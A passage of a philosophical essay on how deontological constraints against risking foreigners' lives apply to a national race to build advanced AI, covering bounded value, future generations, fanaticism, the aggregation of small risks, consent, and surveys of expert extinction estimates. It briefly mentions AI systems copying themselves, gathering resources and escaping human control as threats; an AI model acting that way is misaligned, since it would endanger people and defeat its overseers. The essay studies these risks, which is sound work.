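Some people think it hardly matters how likely extinction is, because the loss would be total. Compton came close to this view in preferring Nazi rule to any risk of ending mankind.

If any chance of catastrophe is enough to reach the threshold, however, the threshold is useless. Huemer points out that almost anyone might conceivably produce a masterpiece with enough training. So a donor who put masterpieces above everything else and counted every chance of one would have to give all her money to art and none to the poor. Similarly, a government can hardly ever be certain that a policy has no effect on human survival. Racing might lead to extinction, but so might holding back, if a more careless rival then built the dangerous system. Under this rule, the government could break any constraint to prevent either.

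A defender who wants to count only realistic dangers needs some way to decide which ones are realistic, and the obvious way is to set a minimum probability.

#### Bounded value

Under the bounded-value rule, chances count in proportion to their size, but each additional life saved adds less value, and the total approaches a cap. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, and Black (2020) used standard decision theory in this way to defend absolute moral priorities.

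The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration caps the value of saving lives at 100 and sets the disvalue of killing an innocent person at 1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a killing that is certain, because 100 is less than 1,000. But a risk r of killing has a disvalue of only r × 1,000, so the benefits can outweigh it as long as r is below 10%. An absolutist who adopts these values can drive a car or run a hospital without giving up the absolute rule.

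With these figures, preventing a 1% chance of extinction is worth at most 1, which could justify at most a 0.1% risk of killing. What the certain loss of 500,000 is worth depends on how quickly the value approaches the cap. For illustration, let the value of saving n lives be

V(n) = 100 × n ÷ (n + h),

where h is the number of lives that earns half the maximum. If h is a million, preventing the loss of 500,000 is worth about 33. The certain loss therefore counts about 33 times as much as the possible extinction. By expected deaths, the possible extinction counts 164 times as much as the certain loss.

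A threshold deontologist would not give killing a disvalue of 1,000, because no number of lives could then justify it. She can make the constraint give way at a million lives by lowering the disvalue to 50, which is the value of preventing a million certain deaths. Preventing everyone's certain death is still worth just under 100, so a chance of extinction lifts the constraint only if it is slightly more than 50%. A government that followed this rule would have to keep the constraint even when breaking it would prevent a 49% chance that everyone dies. If h is a billion and the threshold stays at a million lives, the required chance falls to about 0.11%, and the 1% chance is easily enough. The verdict therefore depends on the shape of the value curve, which nobody knows how to determine.

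It is also hard to see why the value of saving lives should level off. In the encyclopedia's example, someone chooses between a million dollars for certain and an absurdly small chance of a blank cheque. Most people would reasonably take the million, because each extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. But a third person's life does not matter less because a rescuer has already saved two others. If h is a million, the certain death of a billion people counts as 99.90 and a 99.9% chance that everyone dies counts as 99.89, so a government with these values should prefer the second.

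Caps are much more plausible for minor harms. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, consider the view that no number of small ailments could outweigh an innocent life. They describe a cap on the importance of ailments as a promising way to handle risks to life, but they go on to argue against it. A cap on the value of national wealth or prestige makes similar sense. If a government accepted one, no amount of prosperity from winning an AI race could justify more than a limited risk of killing foreigners. But the government could not use that cap to dismiss a small chance of extinction.

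### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future people from living. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that 10^16 people (ten quadrillion) could still live on Earth if its population stays at a billion for the next billion years and each person lives for a century. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue that the expected future population is enormous even on conservative estimates.

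If each lost future life counts as much as a death, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of ten million lives, ten times the threshold of one million. Only about eight of those lives belong to people now alive. The table gives the chance of extinction at which the expected loss reaches the threshold.

| Lives that extinction would end or prevent | Chance that reaches the threshold |
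|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people now alive) | 1 in 8,200 |
| 10^14 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10^16 | 1 in 10 billion |

One in ten billion is a very small chance. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive cuts a person's risk of death by about one in a billion, which is ten times as much. If a one-in-ten-billion reduction in extinction risk were enough to reach the threshold, a government could break almost any constraint whenever it liked, because it could plausibly claim that a trade agreement or a change in its defence budget would reduce the risk by that much.

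Its opponents could claim the opposite with equal confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when the possible outcomes are this large, a tiny change in a probability greatly changes the expected loss. Nobody can estimate an AI policy's effect on human survival to within one part in ten billion, so whether the threshold is crossed, and in which direction, would depend on differences too small to measure.

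One way to avoid this is to raise the threshold along with the number of lives that count. If 10^16 lives count, the threshold must be about 1.2 trillion lives for the constraint to give way only when the chance of extinction reaches 1 in 8,200. But then a disaster that killed seven billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not reach the threshold, even if it were certain.

Another way is to leave out lives that never begin. Southan (2022) notes in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* that philosophers disagree about whether adding happy people to the world is good in itself. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. The billions of people killed in an extinction would still count. This approach fits a threshold measured in deaths, since that measure already excludes people who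 never exist.

It has an awkward consequence for the AI race, however. Greaves and MacAskill observe that some AI disasters would make the lives of a large future population worse without ending humanity, and that most plausible views about future people count this as a loss. Permanent rule by a tyrannical rival could be such a disaster. Suppose each of 10^16 future people would lose 1% of the value of a life under it, for a total loss equal to 10^14 lives. A 1-in-10,000 chance of this disaster would then have an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the certain death of everyone now alive.

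Someone who counts future people living under a rival's rule, but not the future people who would never exist because of extinction, will therefore favour almost any AI race. That is a reason to doubt this way of counting. A government that wants to count harm to people centuries from now should explain why it would matter so much less if those people never lived. If it cannot, it should probably count both losses or neither.

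### The stakes-sensitivity argument

The distant future could matter enormously without governments being obliged to act on it. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that in today's most important decisions, the effects on the far future matter most. They distinguish a claim about which options are best from a claim about what people ought to do, and use a stakes-sensitivity argument to get from the first to the second.

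Its first premise is that an agent ought to choose an option close to the best if the stakes for the world are very high, no serious constraint stands in the way, and her permissions to do something else are comparatively minor. The second premise is that today's most important decisions meet these conditions, because the future could be so large. It follows that people ought to choose options close to the best in those decisions.

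A threshold deontologist should find the first premise easy to accept. Greaves and MacAskill note that in wartime people may lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families or avoid serious danger. They also mention Thomas Nagel's observation that public morality gives more weight to consequences than private morality does, and suggest that the higher stakes of government decisions partly explain this.

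Greaves and MacAskill's argument cannot justify a race that breaks the constraint against endangering foreigners, because it applies only where there is no serious constraint. They think their view would not justify atrocities such as those of the French Revolution, even if these had good long-term effects, because serious constraints are much closer to absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good.

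The argument can, however, limit national partiality. In the ordinary case, where losing an AI race would make citizens somewhat less prosperous and influential, their government's permission to protect their prosperity and influence is minor compared with a chance that everyone dies. The argument then has the same effect as a ceiling on partiality. It does not settle the hardest case, where losing would mean tyranny, because the permission is not minor there and the first premise does not apply.

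#### Objections from limited duties

In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise. She holds that the duty to help others is itself limited. People must help often enough, but they may choose whom to help and how, and they have no general duty to do the most good, even when doing so would require little sacrifice.

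*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers Unruh with a choice between two buttons. One saves a drowning person, the other supports the arts, and only the first press works. Some people may think you are free to support the arts. But if the life-saving button would instead prevent a genocide, choosing the arts would be indecent. The example makes it hard to believe that people remain free to choose whom to help however high the stakes. Unruh's defence concerns failures to help, so a government whose race endangers people abroad would need a different defence.

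#### Objections to adding up small claims

Andreas Mogensen raises another objection, about aggregation, the adding up of benefits to different people. An outcome may be much better because a vast number of people each gain a little. Some philosophers deny that these small gains can add up to a strong duty, at least when somebody else has much more to lose. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with these views, including in cases of risk, and traces the conflict to the principle behind the stakes-sensitivity argument. He thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these views directly than to accommodate them.

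Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His enlistment made almost no difference to any other individual's prospects, but he may still have had a duty to enlist, and the natural explanation is that so much was at stake. They acknowledge in a footnote that he wasn't giving up a chance to save many identified people. An AI policy that sacrificed known victims for a slightly better chance of a long future would be a less favourable example for their argument.

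The objection is much stronger against a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction than against a 1% chance. At one in a billion, each living person's risk of death is about as large as the risk a person avoids by wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive. Almost all of the expected loss comes from future people, each of whom would gain only a minute chance of existing if the risk were removed. At 1%, each of the 8.2 billion people alive faces a one-in-a-hundred risk of being killed, and someone who refuses to add up small claims can still take each of those people's claims seriously.

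#### Who the future people will be

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen connects the argument with the non-identity problem. Policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a policy that changes the distant future also changes who will live in it. People who had bad lives under one policy would not have existed under another, so if their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off.

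Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would excuse governments from most of their duty to fight climate change, since almost all the expected damage would fall on people not yet born. This is a good reason to think future people count for something, but it does not establish that they count as much as people now alive, or that their interests can lift a constraint that protects the living.

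### Fanaticism and tiny probabilities

Someone who counts 10^16 future lives and applies the expected-deaths rule will let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide what to do. Philosophers call this fanaticism. A view is fanatical if it implies that, for any certain good and any probability, however small, there is some larger good such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the certain good. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let the thousand die and save no one.

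Most people would save the thousand, or at least think it permissible. But a consistent theory that allows this has its own problems. Greaves and MacAskill report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a guaranteed benefit and then offers a series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a vastly better result. Taking each step seems sensible, yet enough of them lead to a minute chance of an astronomical benefit. Anyone with consistent preferences who wants to avoid that conclusion must refuse at some step, where no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability.

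The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a simpler argument from the point of view of the people affected. Imagine a million patients with a fatal disease. A doctor can cure one of them, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-million chance of curing them all and giving each slightly better health than before. Each patient has the same chance of a cure either way, but the second option's cure is slightly better, so every patient should prefer that option even though it will almost certainly cure nobody.

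The same reasoning applies to extinction. A disaster certain to kill a random 1% of the world's population would kill 82 million people. Each person would face the same risk of dying as from a 1% chance that everyone dies. If the world's people would have no reason to prefer either danger for their own sakes, a government has some reason to treat a 1% chance of extinction as equivalent to 82 million deaths. Some would think the chance of extinction worse, because the certain disaster would leave 99% of people alive to carry on their families and countries.

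There are also strong arguments against fanaticism. If the amount of good at stake has no limit, a gamble can be better than every result it could produce. Suppose a machine tosses a coin until it lands tails, doubling the number of lives it saves with each extra toss. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, although the actual number is always finite. Someone who maximised expected lives saved would prefer the gamble to any result it produced, and might even pay not to learn the result.

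Some philosophers therefore propose ignoring probabilities below some very low level, such as one in a million. This has the main weaknesses of the 5% minimum, since nobody can justify the exact figure. Small chances also add up, so a government that ignored a separate one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in each of 100,000 decisions would accept a total risk of nearly 10%. Greaves and MacAskill add that people's intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable. They tentatively reject the fanaticism objection, though they consider it one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

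They also doubt that the objection applies to whole societies. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That estimate rests more on judgement than data, but a government whose choices change the danger by anything like this much cannot dismiss it as too unlikely to consider.

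If only living people count, a cut-off of one in a million would not change any verdict of the expected-deaths rule in the example, because that rule already requires a chance of extinction about 120 times as high. The cut-off matters only if lost future lives count too. It would then stop a government from breaking a constraint over a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but not over a chance of one in 100,000, which carries about 82,000 expected deaths among people now alive.

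## When imposing a small risk breaks the constraint, and how risks add up

A government that races to build AI may end up killing nobody, so deontologists have to decide how likely an act must be to kill innocent people before the constraint against killing them applies.

### Any risk, certainty or a limit

Huemer asks how an absolutist, who holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong, should treat an act that has some probability p of killing one. She could forbid the act whenever p is above zero, but then she could not drive a friend to the airport, because she might hit a pedestrian. She could forbid it only when p is 100%, but almost nothing is certain, so her rule would hardly ever apply. Or she could pick a limit, t, somewhere in between, so that good enough results would justify the act when p is below t but no results would when p is above it.

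Threshold deontologists have the same three options, except that above t they require very high stakes, while an absolutist refuses altogether. They still need to know where the stricter standard begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 0.1% as a possible limit for killing and reports the objection that nobody can say why it should not be 0.2% or 0.01%. Ellis made the same objection to a threshold of 1,000 lives.

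Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive the number. He imagines that he has tickets to a game but half remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon, and he can't reach her to ask. He assumes that keeping a promise is better than any morally neutral act, that breaking one is worse, and that if he made no promise, the game would be more enjoyable than painting.

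He then asks how likely each option is to be at least as good as each possible result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he promised. Painting is certain to be better than a broken promise, while going to the game has only a 50% chance of that. Each option has a 50% chance of being at least as good as a guilt-free afternoon at the game, and only painting could turn out to be a kept promise. Painting therefore does at least as well at every level and better at some, a relation called stochastic dominance, and it is hard to see what reason anyone could have for choosing the game. The limit is one half, because below that the game is more likely than painting to be at least as good as a guilt-free afternoon, and painting no longer dominates.

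The argument needs only weak assumptions, and it also works if promises have great but finite weight, as threshold deontologists hold. But the limit falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that the agent's team will lose and spoil his afternoon. The simple version also treats white lies and killings alike. A judge who punished defendants with a 49% chance of being innocent would appal almost everyone. Tarsney accepts that there may be other reasons to be more careful, so his result is best read as an upper limit on acceptable risk. It would rule out racing if the race would probably kill people abroad, but it doesn't settle most of the dispute.

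### Two skiers

Any limit on acceptable risk faces a problem when someone takes several risks. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), show this with two skiers on separate slopes. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The marksman believes that he may kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but never someone who endangers them unknowingly. He can't tell which kind either skier is.

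Let t be 10%, and suppose there is an 8% chance that each skier is innocent, independently of the other. The marksman may shoot either one, because 8% is below the limit. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.92 × 0.92) = 15.4%,

which is above it. So he may shoot the first skier and he may shoot the second, but he may not shoot both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

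If he tries to avoid this problem by judging each shot separately, he gets a very strange result. Suppose he can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act has a 15.4% chance of killing an innocent person, so the limit forbids it, even though he would be allowed to kill the same two people with two bullets.

Tarsney defends judging choices separately. He thinks deontologists already do this when they forbid a lie that would save the speaker from having to tell five more later. On his view, the marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices if he could also have shot them separately. If the only possible shot hits both, he makes one choice and must let all twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. A government could also use this view to avoid the limit. A parliament that renewed an AI programme every year for twenty years would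 make twenty choices, each below the limit, whereas approving all twenty years at once would be a single choice that might exceed it.

Another option is to apply the limit to the combined risk of everything a person does. Huemer tests this on criminal courts. Suppose that a society's limit for punishing the innocent is 10% and that each convicted defendant has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being innocent. After about 1,050 convictions, the chance that the courts have punished at least one innocent person passes 10%, and they would have to stop convicting people. If each jury counted only its own risks, the standard of proof would depend on the jurors' earlier convictions. A new jury might convict at 95% certainty, while one that had already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of being innocent would need 99%.

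### A limit for each person

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that a constraint protects individuals, so the limit should apply to the risk that each individual faces. Each skier has an 8% chance of being wrongfully killed. Nobody faces a 15.4% chance, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Courts can stay open as well, because any particular innocent person is unlikely to be convicted, even though some almost certainly will be.

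This reply is appealing because a skier can complain on his own behalf only about the danger to himself. Huemer, like Jackson and Smith, answers that the problem returns when several risks fall on the same person. If two acts each have an independent 8% chance of killing her, each is below the limit but together they exceed it. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer.

He also raises a more damaging objection. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end the war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. The limit on the risk to each innocent person is 10%.

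| What Joe could do | Risk to each innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Per-person limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who is probably a combatant | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbids it |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are probably all combatants | 10% | 50 | Allows it |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million civilians, chosen at random | 10% | 1 million | Allows it |

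If Joe's only options are to shoot the brother or destroy a city, the per-person limit requires him to destroy a city. A defender of the limit could add that the number of people at risk also matters, which would rule out the missile. But that would not explain why exposing one man to a 10.1% risk is worse than exposing 500 people to a 10% risk.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives an extreme version of the objection. In his example, driving to a shop for new running shoes would release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person, who could be anyone on Earth. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far less than a driver may impose on a passenger, yet he surely may not make the trip.

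### Weights or kinds of act

Huemer's own solution drops the limit and gives wrongs a finite weight, as the weighted sum behind the sliding rule does. A probability p of killing an innocent person then counts as p × m lives. If m is 100, shooting one skier counts as 8 lives and saves 10, so the marksman may do it. Shooting both counts as 16 and saves 20, so he may do that too, however many bullets he uses. If m is 1,000, he may shoot neither. The verdict on shooting both always matches the verdict on shooting each, because expected wrongs add up.

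Another of Tarsney's arguments against absolutists shows how well the sliding rule handles combined risks. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. It seems that a thousand people may each do the same, with different victims and different groups to save. One person could then take all thousand risks over her lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing one button that has the same effect. If the risks are then linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and she knows their names, she is killing ten people to save 10,000.

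An absolutist has to object at some step, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one is where a thousand choices become one. A threshold deontologist who uses the sliding rule doesn't have to object at any step, because the ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is the same throughout. It is 1,000 to one both for a 1% chance of killing one person to save ten and for killing ten people to save 10,000. If m is 1,000 or less, she can accept every step, and if it is higher, she rejects the first. Ordinary judgement seems to support her view, since the participants studied by Nelkin and colleagues cared about the ratio and not about the chance of killing as such.

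Tenenbaum thinks that multiplying wrongs by probabilities belongs to consequentialism. If killing is wrong because it is disrespectful, it does not follow that imposing a tenth of the risk is a tenth as disrespectful. He prefers rules about kinds of act, such as that one ought not to kill, that one may endanger a life only for a very significant good, and that one may impose trivial risks for small goods. Probability alone does not decide which kind an act belongs to. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car may be more likely to die than a man he fires at from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering someone.

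On this view, the marksman may shoot a skier only if he knows that the skier is an attacker. If each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, he presumably doesn't know this, so he may shoot neither and there are no permitted risks to add up. Whether someone knows something also seems to depend on the stakes. The owner of a placid llama may know that it won't spit at a child, but when he learns that its saliva would leave her in agony for life, the same evidence no longer seems enough for knowledge. Engineers might likewise know that an AI system is safe enough to sell without knowing that it is safe enough to stake everyone's life on.

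But knowledge about single acts does not always extend to a long series of them. A soldier may know each time he fires that his target is a combatant, and also know that in a long enough war he will probably kill a civilian by mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permitted acts can add up to something forbidden, and considers this an advantage of his view. He thinks this depends on whether the acts together make up a different kind of act. Firing six revolvers at Mary, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is about as likely to kill her as firing one revolver with four bullets in it, and it is the same kind of act. A system of criminal justice differs in kind from a trial, so a society may run such a system even though it will convict some innocent people.

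An AI race looks more like the revolvers, because each new system endangers the same people in the same way. Courts protect the people they put at risk, but a racing state endangers foreigners mainly for the benefit of others. This weakens any reply from a government that its programme is like a court because it is an institution with public purposes. Tenenbaum's approach seems right about this difference, though it gives no number that two governments could write into a treaty.

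### People in suitcases

If each person's own risk is what matters, then an act that lowers everyone's risk should be permissible even if it kills somebody. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) examines a view of this kind, ex-ante deontology, which keeps the usual constraints but holds that one should act in everyone's interest where possible. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes Kowalczyk's cases in detail.

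A runaway trolley is about to kill two people on the track. Pushing a third person off a footbridge above them would stop the trolley but kill that person. Most deontologists forbid this. Now suppose that all three people are inside closed suitcases and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge lowers each person's chance of dying from two in three to one in three, so all three should want you to push.

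Kowalczyk argues that the view breaks down when choices take time. Suppose it takes an hour to push the suitcase off, and after half an hour you will see who is in it. If it is A, pushing is no longer in A's interest, so you must stop, having frightened A for nothing. You knew from the start that this would happen. You could resolve to carry out the plan whoever you saw. But then a plan made before anyone knew who would be where would permit you to kill someone you can identify, which is what deontologists want to forbid.

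Caspar Hare devised another case that challenges deontologists who refuse to push even a closed suitcase. A second track has its own trolley and suitcases full of sand in the same three positions. One button moves A to the matching place on the second track and topples whatever is on the footbridge there, which stops that trolley. This lowers A's risk from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else, so it seems right to press it. The same is true of a button for B and a button for C. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the suitcase off the first bridge, so the agglomeration problem arises even without a limit on risk.

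Kowalczyk concludes that we have to choose between commonsense deontology and a more consequentialist morality, and he recommends the latter. The essay makes the stronger claim that deontologists have no plausible reply. But they can plausibly reply that we should judge the three presses as a single plan, as the police should judge the plan to lead a thousandth person into the building. The drawback is that they must then say that pressing a button that helps A and harms nobody can be wrong because of what the presser will do next.

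The suitcase example could support the argument that racing makes everyone safer. If a careful leader of the kind Aschenbrenner describes did lower everyone's risk of extinction, foreigners too would have reason to want it to race. Extinction also avoids the difficulty about time, because nobody would later turn out to be the only victim. This defence does not apply to a race that raises the risk, and it is weak if the likely disaster is a war in a region that everyone can already identify, since the people there know they are the ones at risk.

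### When every risk falls on the same people

A per-person limit on risk either allows both a 1% risk of death to one person and the same risk to everyone at once, or forbids both. The expected loss is a hundredth of a life in the first case and 82 million lives in the second. Anyone who thinks the second is much worse has to count how many people are at risk as well as how much risk each of them faces.

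Repeated risks also matter far more here than they do in court. Different trials endanger different defendants, but every step in an AI race endangers the same 8.2 billion people, so Huemer's concession that such cases are rare does not help. Suppose that a state's programme carries a 0.5% chance of extinction in each year that humanity survives. Over 20 years the total is

1 − 0.995^20 = 9.5%,

and each person alive throughout has faced all of it. With a limit of 1%, the programme passes every year and fails badly as a whole.

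Risks also add up across countries. If five countries each add a 0.3% risk of catastrophe, each stays within a limit of 0.5%, but together they add about 1.5% if the risks are independent. If all five systems would fail in the same circumstances, the total would be closer to 0.3%.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a similar warning about companies. He discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a Faust parameter, the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2% for AI development as a whole, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that if a company treated 2% as acceptable for one new model, that risk would presumably be acceptable for its next model too, and for its competitors' models. After 35 such releases,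 humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

#### Single acts, whole policies or all actors

A limit on single acts is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to evade, because a developer barred from releasing a model with a 1% risk could release three with 0.4% each. A limit on whole policies prevents this and suits governments, which make decisions by adopting programmes and budgets. But it would still allow the five actors to add a combined risk of 1.5%.

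The limit on extinction risk should therefore cover all actors jointly. A woman in Nairobi has no reason to care whose system kills her. Similarly, a radiation limit would do little to protect a worker if each machine in the building could expose him to the full permitted dose. Huemer finds it implausible that one person's act could become wrong because somebody else took a risk yesterday. He is right about juries, whose verdicts affect different defendants, but the idea is much less strange when a handful of governments are adding to a single danger to everyone.

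A joint limit is harder to share out. If the total is 0.5%, equal shares for five actors would be about 0.1% each, but the first to race could use up the whole allowance. If one state has already done so, the others must add no further risk under the limit. This is unfair to the states that were careful, but if they raced too, the added risk would also fall on billions of people who broke no limit. A state whose programme would lower the total, for instance by making a rival's reckless system less likely, would not need a share.

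The joint limit can't be zero either. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo, for example, helped start the First World War. He considers a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone, which comes to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight, but doesn't think it alone is enough to prohibit the release.

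Whatever the limit, somebody has to show that a programme stays within it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. Häggström compares this with the physicists who judged it very unlikely that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere but recommended further work. He argues that AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. By the same reasoning, a state that cannot estimate the risk from its programme may not assume that the risk is below the limit.

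### Risk without permission

People accept many risks from others, often because they have agreed to them or because they impose similar risks in return. Häggström imagines riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström contrasts the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

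Häggström asks for democratic consent rather than the consent of every person affected, because if each person had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and technological progress would stop. With anything less than a veto, some people would bear risks they had refused, which is not informed consent in the medical sense. He wants democratic consent to come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. However, an American election could show only what Americans accept.

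The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes that exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable without her consent, but only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition because the people whom drivers endanger also use the roads. An AI race between two or three powers seems to fail it, since most countries cannot race and may gain little from whoever wins. Contractualists, who look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about whether to judge such risks in advance or by their results.

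## What current risk estimates imply for the AI race under each rule

To apply any of these rules, a government needs to know how much racing would raise the chance of catastrophe and how much it would lower the chance that a rival wins. Almost all published estimates instead give the total chance that AI leads to disaster.

### Estimates of the total risk

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals the year before. The results, released in September 2026 and summarised in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), cover 1,580 people. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%.

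The estimates behind these figures vary widely. A quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field cannot agree on anything.

Only about one in ten of those invited to the survey replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. That is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and the views of those who did not answer are unknown. The organisers also believe the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers are almost two years old.

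Answers also varied with the wording of the question. In the 2023 edition, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across wordings. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised that edition after its 5% median made headlines. AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* attributes doubts about the method to misunderstandings.

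Some people inside the industry give higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, then put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

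Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. Another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative, with too many from safety teams. The interviewees know the technology well, but a dozen such interviews cannot show what AI developers in general believe.

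Others give no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg analysis, reports that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next best answer is "probably not", though with worrying odds. The analysis relies on polls by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and later scores their accuracy.

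Some critics reject estimating the risk at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one popular story, in which an AI designs and releases a plague. He thinks the attempt would more likely fail, because making a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and surroundings right. In the same article, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says extinction is the most likely outcome.

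Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a 10% chance of extinction as one tests a weather forecast. But a government that races is acting on some estimate of the risk, even if it refuses to give a number. If it gives each citizen ten times a foreigner's weight and races to cut a rival's chance of victory by ten percentage points, it is acting as though the race adds no more than about 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk. The political scientist James Fearon makes a related objection, asking how anyone can define a superintelligence that by hypothesis we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were dangerous before modern medicine, when people could hardly conceive of them.

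*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, when asked the AI Impacts question, also gave a median answer of 10%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' answers are not 241 independent opinions. The models learn from text that people write, probably including reports of the surveys.

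The estimates also concern different events. The AI Impacts question includes a permanent loss of human control, which people could survive, so a 10% answer does not imply 820 million expected deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about disasters that kill at least a tenth of the world's population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts as catastrophic any outcome with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Human extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as a disaster with a million deaths.

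### The risk that racing adds

A survey respondent who says 10% has already taken a view on whether states will race. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that they will, and that the risk would be 4% if they held back. Her risk given a race must then be 11.5%, because

0.8 × 11.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 10%,

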